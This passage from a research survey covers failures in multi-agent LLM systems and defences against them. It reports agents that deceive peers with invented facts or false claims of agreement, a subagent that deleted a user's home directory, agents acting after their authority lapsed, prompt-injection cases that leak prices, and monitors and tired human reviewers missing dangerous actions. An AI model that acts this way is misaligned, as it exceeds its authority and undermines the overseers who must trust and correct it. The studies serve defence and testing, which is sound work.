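| Receivers score the answers (the filter by Lee and colleagues) | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Training the honest agents to resist the attack | 71.3% | 68.8% |

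The three filters recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. A filter that looks for bad answers has trouble catching a message that reads like a good one, especially when the agent scoring the message already believes it. In the meeting game, having receivers score the answers cut agreement from 46% to 25% even without an insider, so a defence could harm a company more than the occasional attack would.

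Training worked much better, and it also protected the agents from another team's insider. But Ju and colleagues didn't retrain their insider against the trained agents, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it. Also, many companies rent their models and can't train them this way.

A company can change its communication rules more easily. In the meeting game, the insider had no effect when it could reach only one other agent. In the debates, one of its tricks was to claim that the group had already agreed, and software that displays the real vote count would expose that claim. The purchasing company goes further by having its reviewers vote before they see one another's votes. This keeps an insider from persuading the other reviewers, but it also keeps an honest reviewer from telling them about something they ought to know.

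### Lying informants and split facts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes one experiment on agents that believe a liar and another on agents that fail to use what an honest colleague knows.

In the first experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on overlapping reports from four informants, which were scripts rather than models. One informant lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but it could work out who was lying because false reports would eventually contradict the honest ones. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even at higher rates of lying, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

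The second experiment used a design that psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose four agents must choose between sellers A and B. All four know the same three facts in A's favour, and each also knows a different fact in B's favour. All seven facts are equally important. Each agent sees three points for A and one for B, so it leans towards A. Unless they pool their facts, which would show four points for B against three for A, they vote unanimously for the worse seller. That vote would meet every classical condition for agreement, and there is no dishonest report to filter out.

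Psychologists have studied this failure in people since 1985. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis, which found that when some facts are known to only one member, groups spend much more time on the facts everyone has. It also found that these groups solve fewer problems than groups in which everyone has all the facts.

To measure how much accuracy a group loses when the facts are split among its members, a tester can give all the facts to one agent. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses that agent's accuracy as the upper limit for the group. If the agent can solve a problem alone and the group fails, the failure comes from how the members share information, not from the difficulty of the reasoning.

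In Anthropic's version, groups of four discussed choices such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Each model took part in 400 discussions. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Guessing between the two options would have been right half the time, but the shared facts led most of these groups to the worse one.

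The published results don't separate cases in which an agent never mentioned its fact from cases in which the others ignored it. The distinction matters for choosing a fix, because requiring each agent to list what it knows before the discussion would help with the first problem but wouldn't make the others pay attention to the list.

### Why more suspicion fixes one failure and worsens the other

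An agent that contradicts the rest of the group may be lying, or it may be the only one that knows something important. The others often can't tell which from its message alone, and neither can a filter. If the agent that reported a delivery time of 1,000 days was the only one that knew the factory had burned down, the trimming filter threw away the only report that took the fire into account.

In the example with two sellers, suppose a fifth, dishonest agent joins the group and invents two more facts in A's favour. If the others believe everything they hear, they count five points for A and four for B, so they choose the wrong seller. To protect themselves, they could disregard any fact that only one agent reports. That removes both inventions, but it also removes all four true facts about B, and A wins by three to none. The group chooses B only if it can find out which of the facts reported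 by a single agent are true.

Anthropic argues that making agents more trusting or more suspicious will therefore fix one failure by worsening the other. This fits Berdoz and colleagues' finding that a warning about traitors made honest agents less likely to agree. But the tradeoff assumes that the group's ability to judge claims stays the same. Mythos 5 did well in both of Anthropic's experiments, so a model that is better at telling true claims from false ones can reduce both failures. All the models in those experiments were Anthropic's own. The informants also followed a script, so an insider that argues back might be harder for Mythos 5 to resist.

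People rely on institutions as well as judgment to deal with dishonesty. Anthropic cites reputations, which people risk losing if they lie, and courts, which treat testimony from interested parties with caution but still protect a lone witness. Agents usually have no reputation to lose and don't remember who misled them last time. Anthropic hasn't tested whether giving them such institutions would help.

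A simpler rule would require any agent that makes a decisive claim to attach its source, and a second agent to check it. The purchasing company could also give two reviewers access to the register of companies, ideally running on different models. The informants' lies were detectable only because their reports overlapped, and shared access would create the same kind of overlap, though it would require more lookups. To test either rule, the company could plant a false claim in some orders and a true, decisive fact known to only one reviewer in others, then count how often the group accepts each. If the group accepts both less often, the rule has only made it more suspicious.

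## How does delegation give agents authority they should not have?

Even an honest message can lead an agent to do something nobody authorised if the agent can't tell what the original requester was entitled to. That information can be lost at every handoff in a delegation chain.

### One request, three handoffs

Suppose a marketing employee asks the manager agent for a quote for 20 headsets, up to $2,000, and tells it not to order anything until she has seen the price. The manager agent asks the supplier reviewer to check the seller, and the supplier reviewer asks the credit agency's agent for a report.

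The employee's identity is lost when the manager logs in to the company's systems with its own account. The login proves which program is calling, but not whose request it is carrying out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions, called authentication and authorisation. The purpose is lost if the manager writes only "check this seller", because the reviewer no longer knows that the purchase is small and may order a full financial investigation. The scope grows if the manager hands over its whole login when the reviewer needs one file. The instruction to wait is lost if the manager summarises the job as "buy 20 headsets".

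In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had never authorised.

Xu and colleagues built 600 office tasks to measure how often agents overstep when nobody attacks them. In one task, the agents must check and prepare pending supplier payments but issue none until the user approves, although the tools for issuing them are available throughout. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a forbidden step in 0.4% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one layer of supervisors and 19.8% with three. It stayed below 1% in networks of up to eight agents without a supervisor, so the number of agents doesn't explain the rise.

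When agents lost the user's restriction, the loss began at the first handoff in more than 70% of cases, regardless of the hierarchy's depth. Deeper hierarchies mostly gave agents more opportunities to act without the restriction after they had already lost it. They also involved more handoffs and more exposure to tools, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

The mix of models also mattered. Hierarchies running entirely on GPT-5.6 Sol took forbidden steps in 1.0% of tasks, compared with 24.9% when Sol led a team of cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano agents. Sol often dropped the restriction when it restated the task. Sol workers usually avoided the forbidden steps anyway, but Nano workers didn't, so a company that tested only Sol would have missed the problem.

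### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told it to save some output under the name of the billing file in that directory. The user had no right to touch the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the problem to four conditions:

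1. The requester is not entitled to an action.
2. The deputy is entitled to it.
3. The requester sends the deputy a request.
4. The deputy performs the action because of that request.

In the purchasing system, a dishonest seller could add a line to its quotation asking for its rivals' prices. The supplier reviewer copies the line into its summary. The manager mistakes it for the reviewer's own suggestion and e-mails the prices to the seller, who should not have them. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which one agent forwards untrusted text to another with more privileges.

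A deputy can also mix up the permissions of two honest requesters. The manager may be buying headsets for marketing and a microscope for research, with permission to charge each department's budget. If it charges the headsets to research, it uses a valid permission that belongs to a different task. Gallo concludes that the system must check both that the permission is valid and that it came down the same chain as the request.

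### Attenuation

Attenuation is the requirement that a delegate receive no more authority than its delegator holds. If C₀ is the set of permissions at the start of a chain and Cᵢ is the set after i handoffs, then every handoff must satisfy

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

which means that each set is contained in the one before it. The last agent's permissions are therefore all contained in C₀, and a permission that one agent drops can't reappear further down.

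The guarantee depends on where the chain starts. If C₀ is everything the manager can do, the manager can charge research for marketing's headsets without breaking the rule, so C₀ has to be what the employee may ask for. But employees can't spend the company's money themselves, so a literal reading would stop the manager from placing any order. Gallo avoids this by counting the actions a person may cause as well as those they may perform. The table shows how permissions could shrink for the headset request.

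| Holder | Permissions for this request | Further handoffs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Get quotations, have sellers checked, order headsets for up to $2,000 from marketing's budget | 3 |
| Manager | The same, with the order waiting for the employee's approval | 2 |
| Supplier reviewer | Read this seller's file and request one credit report | 1 |
| Credit agency's agent | Read the seller's name and registration number | 0 |

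The last column is a depth limit. It falls at every handoff, so the credit agency's agent can't pass the task to anyone else.

Ordinary software can enforce attenuation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example in which a program compares the permissions a delegate would receive with those the delegator holds, and grants only the overlap. An attachment to a citizen's complaint contains an instruction to pay a refund of 5,000 rupees. One agent passes the instruction on, but it has no right to make payments, so the program doesn't give that right to the next agent. The refund fails even if no agent recognises the trick. The program also logs which permissions it removed and that the instruction came from a retrieved document.

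*MasDrift* shows that attenuation can also leave agents with too little authority. One of the two software guards that Xu and colleagues compared passed a policy down the chain of agents, and each agent could narrow the policy but not widen it. This guard stopped every forbidden action, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required and lowered the completion rate by up to 36.3 percentage points. Agents couldn't foresee which tools later agents would need, so they removed too many permissions.

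The other guard kept a policy outside the chain, based on the user's original request, and checked each action against it. It blocked at most 3.5% of the required calls, but some forbidden actions still got through. A real user might have stopped some of those actions, because the software automatically approved every request for confirmation in these runs. This comparison is a good reason to check actions against the original request as well as using attenuation, which sets an upper limit on authority.

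### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose each handoff has an 8% chance of giving the next agent authority outside the original scope. If the handoffs are independent, the chance that all eight stay within scope is 0.92⁸, or 51.3%. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.92⁸ = 48.7%

Darapaneni and colleagues use this formula and add two controls. Attenuation catches 95% of the failures at each handoff, which leaves a risk of 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4% per handoff and 1 − 0.996⁸ = 3.16% over eight handoffs. A final check on the action catches 90% of the remaining failures.

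| Handoffs | No controls | Attenuation | Attenuation and a final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 22.1% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 8 | 48.7% | 3.16% | 0.32% |

These percentages come from a model, not from measurements of working systems. Darapaneni and colleagues chose the 8%, 95% and 90% for illustration. They simulated 20,000 tasks for each chain length, and the results were within 0.41 percentage points of the formula's, but the simulation uses the same assumptions as the formula, so it only confirms the algebra.

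The most doubtful assumption is that the handoffs fail independently. If a single cause makes all eight succeed or fail together, the chain fails 8% of the time, the same rate as a single handoff. But an attacker who controls what the agents read could push the risk far above 8%.

In the model, every handoff also has the same risk. If that were true, about 36% of first failures in a chain of three would occur at the first handoff. Xu and colleagues found more than 70% there, although they counted lost restrictions, not expanded permissions. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend shortening chains, but a company might gain more by ensuring that the first handoff preserves the user's exact words.

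The 0.32% figure also assumes that the final check catches 90% of what attenuation misses. Both controls would miss the same failures if they relied on the same faulty list of permissions. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested such a mistake. Its monitor blocked all 45 attacks in a benchmark when the initial permissions were correct. When those permissions included one unnecessary outside address, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked as designed.

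Neither control affects goal drift, in which agents reinterpret a task without seeking extra permissions. Darapaneni and colleagues estimate goal drift at 34% over eight handoffs, again using an assumed rate.

### Permissions that outlast their reason

A permission can become inappropriate between the time an agent receives it and the time the agent uses it. An expiry time limits the damage. In a sample banking policy from *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), permission to send money covers one payment and lasts 30 seconds, and a delegate can't extend either limit. But a fixed permission stays valid until it expires, even if circumstances change. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes treating delegation as a contract whose conditions the system rechecks at each use, such as whether the agent is still running on secure hardware.

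Revocation withdraws a permission early. Suppose the finance officer approves a $12,000 order at 10:00 and withdraws her approval at 10:05, but the manager has already read the approval and places the order at 10:10. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports related problems in 17 security advisories from three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten.

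Santos-Grueiro also tested five models on tasks where their authority could lapse partway through. The prompt stated the rule about authorisation. When nobody told the models that their authority had lapsed, they mostly went ahead anyway, even when they could have looked up whether they still had it. A timely notice stopped nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but it stopped fewer of those by Qwen and Gemma.

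Software can instead check the approval at the moment the action takes effect. In a coding test, a publishing step that checked only whether the files had changed let through all 12 updates whose approval had lapsed, while a step that also checked the approval let through none. In 11 of those 12 cases, the agent then published to a test site where it still had permission, as its instructions allowed.

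The check must confirm that a single approval is both still in force and for the current price. Suppose the officer approves a quotation of $12,000, the seller raises it to $15,000, and she approves the new price but then withdraws that second approval. A badly written program might test separately whether any approval is still in force and whether anyone has approved the current price. Both tests would pass, even though the only approval still in force is for $12,000.

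Stopping an agent may not stop the work it has delegated. An orphaned agent, one that keeps running after its supervisor has stopped, may still have working credentials. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a company can cancel a task, revoke its token and confirm that the program has exited, yet a queued message can still trigger an order. They recommend that the company stop issuing permissions for the cancelled task and make every system that can make a lasting change reject permissions already issued. In a small set of constructed cases, late actions got through in all three runs without the second step and in none of the runs with it.

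Cancelling everything below a stopped task can cut off agents that still have authority from elsewhere. The supplier reviewer, for example, may also be working for research. *VERA* (2026) warns of this error and of the opposite one, where the cancellation misses agents in another organisation. Its rule is to cut off only agents with no other valid chain of authority.

### What *Delegation Without Trust* tested

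In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes, and ask whether the agent can still exceed its delegated authority. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen credential, an agent that obtains extra permissions, and a compromised subagent with too much access. All four succeeded against a system they built to represent common practice, in which every agent shares one broad credential and the model decides which actions are allowed.

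Dantuluri and Sundi then looked for eight protections, including attenuation, revocation, a record tracing each action to a person, and enforcement outside the model. The popular agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen provided none of them by default. MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, provided short-lived credentials and partial versions of some of the other protections, but no attenuation between agents. None of the nine identity and permission standards they reviewed covered all eight.

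This is good evidence about defaults, but not about finished products, whose developers can add protections. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of a model. They inspected CrewAI's and AutoGen's code and read the MCP specification.

They also built a broker, a program that checks permissions between the agents and their tools. It blocked their four attack scenarios and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. In a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised subagent could perform an average of 1.5, compared with all 8,100 under a shared credential. That gap depends on how large they made the company, so the more useful result is that what the subagent could do depended only on its task. A stolen token still worked if the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

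Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't released the broker or tested it with a live model.

### What limits outside the model can't stop

A permission check can stop a confused deputy only if the misuse falls outside the permissions for the task. Suppose the manager may e-mail sellers about prices because it negotiates with them. If it sends one seller the prices of rival sellers, the check allows the e-mail because the sender, the recipient and the type of information are all permitted.

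Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor can't prevent such leaks if it ignores what messages contain. Such a monitor can't distinguish a leak from a harmless message with the same sender, recipient and other recorded details, so it permits both. In a test with 26 attacks, their monitor let three leaks through, all in public comments that the agent was supposed to post. A different monitor, which searched messages for the secret, stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

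A permitted action can also serve the wrong purpose. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao require the model to choose a purpose for each action from an approved list. A hijacked model could still label a fraudulent payment as a bill, so they also check where sensitive details came from. A payment fails this check if the recipient's name appears in an untrusted document but not in the user's request or another trusted source.

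They tested this design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacks on agents that handle tasks such as banking and travel. The attack success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 33.2% to zero, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, by 7.2 percentage points. On the older GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded, partly because the policy had left some sensitive details unprotected. The design also can't detect when the user is the one with the wrong purpose, such as an employee who orders headsets to resell them, because every detail of the order comes from a trusted source.

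Individually permitted actions may also be harmful in combination. An agent that can read customer records and send e-mail outside the company can leak the records. AgentCap lets a company forbid such pairs of permissions and includes a program that checks the policy for dangerous pairs before deployment. In a customer-service policy, the program also detected two contradictory rules that prevented anyone from using the permission to delete a customer.

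The ban on pairs applies within one session, so it wouldn't stop four departments from each ordering a $9,000 machine from the same $30,000. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a similar risk, in which two purchasing agents learn to split their spending so that neither reaches its own limit. They recommend checking total spending across all agents. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting combined actions is one of the main unsolved problems in authorisation.

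### Properties a tester can check

| Property | Test in the purchasing system |
|---|---|
| Authority comes from the requester | Send the same request from two employees with different rights and compare what the manager does |
| Restrictions survive handoffs | Tell the manager to wait for approval, then check each agent's instructions and whether any order goes out |
| Permissions never grow | Have the supplier reviewer ask for the right to spend money |
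| Permissions stay with their task | Run orders for two departments at once and try to charge one to the other's budget |
| Chains end | Have the credit agency's agent try to delegate again |
| A withdrawn approval stops the order | Withdraw it after the manager has read it but before the order goes out |
| Cancelled work stops and other work continues | Stop the manager while a credit report is in a queue, with the reviewer also serving another department |
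| Permitted messages carry no secrets | Put a distinctive false price in one quotation and search for it in e-mails to other sellers |
| Combined actions stay within shared limits | Submit four $9,000 requests against a budget of $30,000 |

Each test needs a matching legitimate request, because a system that refuses every request would pass most of the tests. The tester should also record attempts that a later check blocked. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, for example, separately counts how often an attack gets past a reviewing agent and how often a forbidden action succeeds.

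Some tests will end without a clear answer, for example when an outside provider doesn't reveal whether it has dropped a queued job. Zhu and Wang report such cases as "indeterminate" and never treat a timeout as proof that the work has stopped.

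## When should an agent escalate a decision, and how does that rule fail?

An agent may have permission to place an order and still be unsure whether the order is a good one. The purchasing company's escalation rule is based only on the amount, so orders above $10,000 go to the finance officer and smaller ones don't. A $9,000 order from an untraceable seller can therefore go through without her review, even if the agent has doubts about it, while she has to review a routine $11,000 order from a trusted supplier.

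### The expected-cost rule

A rule that takes doubt into account compares two costs. Suppose a bad order costs the company $500 on average, and a review costs $20 of the officer's time. If p is the chance that an order is bad, placing it without a review has an expected cost of p × $500. The agent should escalate when

p × $500 > $20

or in other words when p is above 4%. The threshold is always the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the agent knows its true chance of error and the reviewer makes no mistakes.

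An agent that misjudges its chance of error can apply the rule correctly and still lose money. Suppose it estimates a 2% chance that an order is bad when the true chance is 10%. It expects to lose $10 by acting alone, so it skips the $20 review. The true expected loss is $50, so the misjudgment costs the company $30 on average. The reverse mistake costs only $10 on average in this example, because an agent that estimates 10% when the true chance is 2% pays $20 to avoid an expected loss of $10.

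Shaikh (2026) proves in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* that, at the cost-minimising threshold, this kind of waste can't exceed the cost of an error times the gap between belief and truth. In both cases, that limit is $500 × 8%, or $40. Shaikh concludes that designers should improve the agent's estimates before they refine the rule that uses them.

An agent's estimates are calibrated if the stated chances match the results, so that about 10% of the orders it rates 10% likely to be bad turn out bad. Calibrated estimates can still be useless for choosing which orders to escalate. If a tenth of all orders are bad, an agent that answers "10%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but it escalates every order. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about any constant prediction.

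The agent must also weigh the company's costs rather than its own penalties. Suppose a reviewer agent loses 1 point for each escalation and 10 points for each bad order it lets through. Its own threshold for escalating is then a 10% chance of error. Even with perfect estimates, it would maximise its score by not sending the officer any order with a 4% to 10% chance of error.

### What language models do with the choice

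DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real decisions: whether hotel guests cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model first made a prediction, then received that prediction back and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most prompts included a hint saying how often a simple statistical rule was right in similar cases. The researchers varied that figure to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

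This point was at about 55% accuracy for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, and above 90% for GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick. The fitted trend for two other models had them escalating most predictions even at 100% accuracy. Size didn't explain the differences, since the larger model escalated less in the GPT-5 family and more in the Qwen family. These prompts didn't specify how bad an error would be, so a low threshold wasn't a mistake in itself. But if a company replaced one model with another, its number of escalations could change sharply under the same written rule.

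The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. A tester should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of decision. The measure is indirect, though, because removing the hint might change a model's escalation rate for reasons other than confidence.

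Agents are also overconfident when asked directly how likely they are to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some predicted a 77% chance but succeeded 22% of the time. Calibration was best when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs in the work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found stated confidence consistently above the success rate, and suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. These scores can still rank cases from most to least doubtful, so the finance officer could review the 20 most doubtful orders each day even if the percentages are wrong.

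### Can prompts or training fix it?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, so the models should escalate when they are less than 75% likely to be right. They also gave the models more room to reason. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| Change to the test | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
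| State the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost barely improved Qwen's choices unless the model also reasoned about it. Training Qwen on worked examples that calculated the expected cost worked better. It then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which the researchers had left out of its training.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because the hint supplied the model's accuracy, which an agent usually doesn't know. Training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. Without the hint, it made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that. When an error was penalized four times as heavily as an escalation, it then made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

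*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) addresses the missing number by training an agent's confidence on whether the whole task eventually succeeded. It reports that a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of the outcome. A company could collect similar data by recording each estimate and checking later which orders went wrong, but it would also have to review some confident decisions to find the errors among them.

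### Passing work from a junior model to a senior one

An agent can also escalate to a stronger model. Shaikh tested this with two small coding models, a junior with 1.5 billion parameters and a senior with 7 billion, on 257 programming tasks that software could check. The junior failed 97 tasks, and the senior solved 54 of these. Even perfect escalation would have left the other 43 unsolved.

The 54 rescues come from running the senior on every task, so they are the most an escalation rule could have achieved. Shaikh then tested a rule that estimated the junior's chance of success while it was still writing and called the senior when the estimate fell below 50%. The rule escalated 37% of the tasks, and the two models together solved 74.7% of all tasks, compared with 62.3% for the junior alone. That is a net gain of 32 tasks out of a possible 54. The two models together wrote about as much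 text as the junior would have written alone, because the rule cut off many doomed attempts early. However, a senior model costs more per word, so the same amount of text can still cost more.

The threshold also rises if the senior can be wrong. In Shaikh's version of the rule, the agent escalates only if its own chance of error exceeds the senior's by more than the cost of escalation divided by the cost of an error. With the purchasing figures and a senior that errs 5% of the time, the threshold rises from 4% to 9%. Shaikh's formula uses the same senior error rate for every task, but the 43 shared failures suggest that seniors do worse on the tasks that juniors escalate.

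Confidently wrong answers are the most dangerous because no threshold catches them. In a separate simulation, Shaikh made a growing share of the junior's failures look like successes. As that share rose from 0% to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate from 47% to 37%. A manager watching only the number of escalations would have thought the junior was improving. Shaikh built this outcome into the simulation, so it can't show how common such answers are in practice, but it shows why a falling escalation rate is poor evidence that a system has become safer.

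### The queue in front of the finance officer

Even perfectly judged escalations need someone to handle them. Suppose the finance officer takes six minutes per order on average, so she can review 10 an hour. If orders arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before she starts on an order:

average wait = λ ÷ (μ × (μ − λ))

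where λ is the number of orders arriving per hour and μ is the number she can review per hour. The last column of the table assumes that late orders keep their place in the queue.

| Orders per hour | Share of her time in use | Average wait | Orders waiting more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | 22% |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 57% |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 76% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 minutes | 87% |

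Raising the load from 8 orders an hour to 9.5 makes the wait nearly five times as long. At 10 or more, the queue keeps growing. An agent that escalates once an hour looks reasonable when tested alone, but ten such agents use up all of the officer's time, even before she has to settle any conflicts between them.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into agent systems, uses a similar formula to connect the escalation rule with staffing. In its example, software holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds and rejects it if no human has answered by then. If the software approved unanswered orders instead, the rule would stop working whenever the reviewers were busy. The 40-second veto window in the Hugging Face incident had this weakness. Rejecting an order can also do harm, such as when a hospital needs the supplies that day.

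*SARC* compares the average wait with the time in which someone can still undo the action. Many answers can come too late even when the average is within that limit. At 5 orders an hour, the average wait is 6 minutes, but more than a fifth of the orders would wait longer than a 10-minute limit. A tester should measure the share of late answers both over a whole day and at the busiest hour.

A company that can't hire more reviewers has to decide what they won't review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on total review time, such as 100 hours a week, with a declared procedure for whatever exceeds it. The company then decides openly what takes priority, instead of leaving overloaded reviewers to quietly hurry. Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers once the load passes a set limit. The expected-cost rule can also account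 for the queue. If each extra review adds $20 in delays to other orders, the total cost of a review is $40 and the threshold rises to 8%.

### Reviewers who stop looking

The queue calculation assumes that the officer reviews the fortieth order as carefully as the first. The best direct evidence against this comes from Anthropic, which had a product to promote. In its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through, the organisers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated filter that Anthropic was introducing to replace these requests blocked 89% of the same commands.

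The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the filter would have blocked in the study. These limitations are less likely to explain the decline over a session. Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people examine some questions more carefully than others. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans may need correcting more often, but it is also plausible that people give more thought to a few meaningful questions than to hundreds of small ones.

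*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. The typical time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which fits a growing backlog. The approval rate for human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents were being updated during this period and the study didn't measure code quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

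Even careful people skip checks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, so a warning alone is unlikely to help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files, so the requests themselves may be part of the problem.

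An inattentive reviewer changes the arithmetic of escalation. If the officer catches only a fraction of bad orders, a review is worth its price when

p × catch rate × $500 > $20

With a catch rate of 13.6%, the threshold is about 29%, and a catch rate of 5% raises it to 80%. Shell commands differ from purchase orders, so these figures only illustrate the effect. But at either catch rate, an order with a 10% chance of being bad would no longer be worth escalating. The company would do better to improve the review, for example by showing the officer what the agent doubts and why. Reid and colleagues recommend measuring the catch rate by planting known errors among the requests.

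Escalating more decisions can let more errors through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. Across 125 agent actions, the best policy escalated 64% and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Finding the point at which extra escalation starts to do harm would require measuring real reviewers. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on, so the assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is too optimistic.

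### The off-switch game

An agent might also decide not to wait for the human. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017 to model this choice. In the game, an agent is considering an action but doesn't know how much the human would value it. The agent can act at once, wait for the human to either approve the action or switch the agent off, or switch itself off. Agent and human both receive the action's value if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

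Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. If the human can tell the two cases apart, waiting is worth 5, because the human approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The agent waits because it is uncertain and the human knows more.

This reason weakens if the human makes mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, describe the agent's belief about the action's value by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and use β for the randomness of the human's choices. They prove that the agent waits exactly when

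|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ (2β)

With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits for the reviewer if the value it expects from acting is between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts if the value is higher and switches itself off if the value is lower. Doubling β halves the range, so if overwork makes a reviewer's decisions more random, even a single agent has less reason to wait for them. Real reviewers don't fit this model exactly, since people who stop looking tend to approve everything, which would make waiting and acting equally good for the agent.

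### Two agents that won't wait for each other

Agrawal and colleagues add a second agent with its own action. The two agents choose simultaneously, without communicating, whether to act, wait or switch off. The human decides for any agent that waits. Everyone receives the same actual payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be. The group counts as corrigible only if both agents waiting is an equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which either agent would do worse by waiting.

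In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Both σ and β equal 1. If both campaigns run, they split one budget, so the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table gives the payoff agent 1 expects, then the payoff agent 2 expects.

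| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
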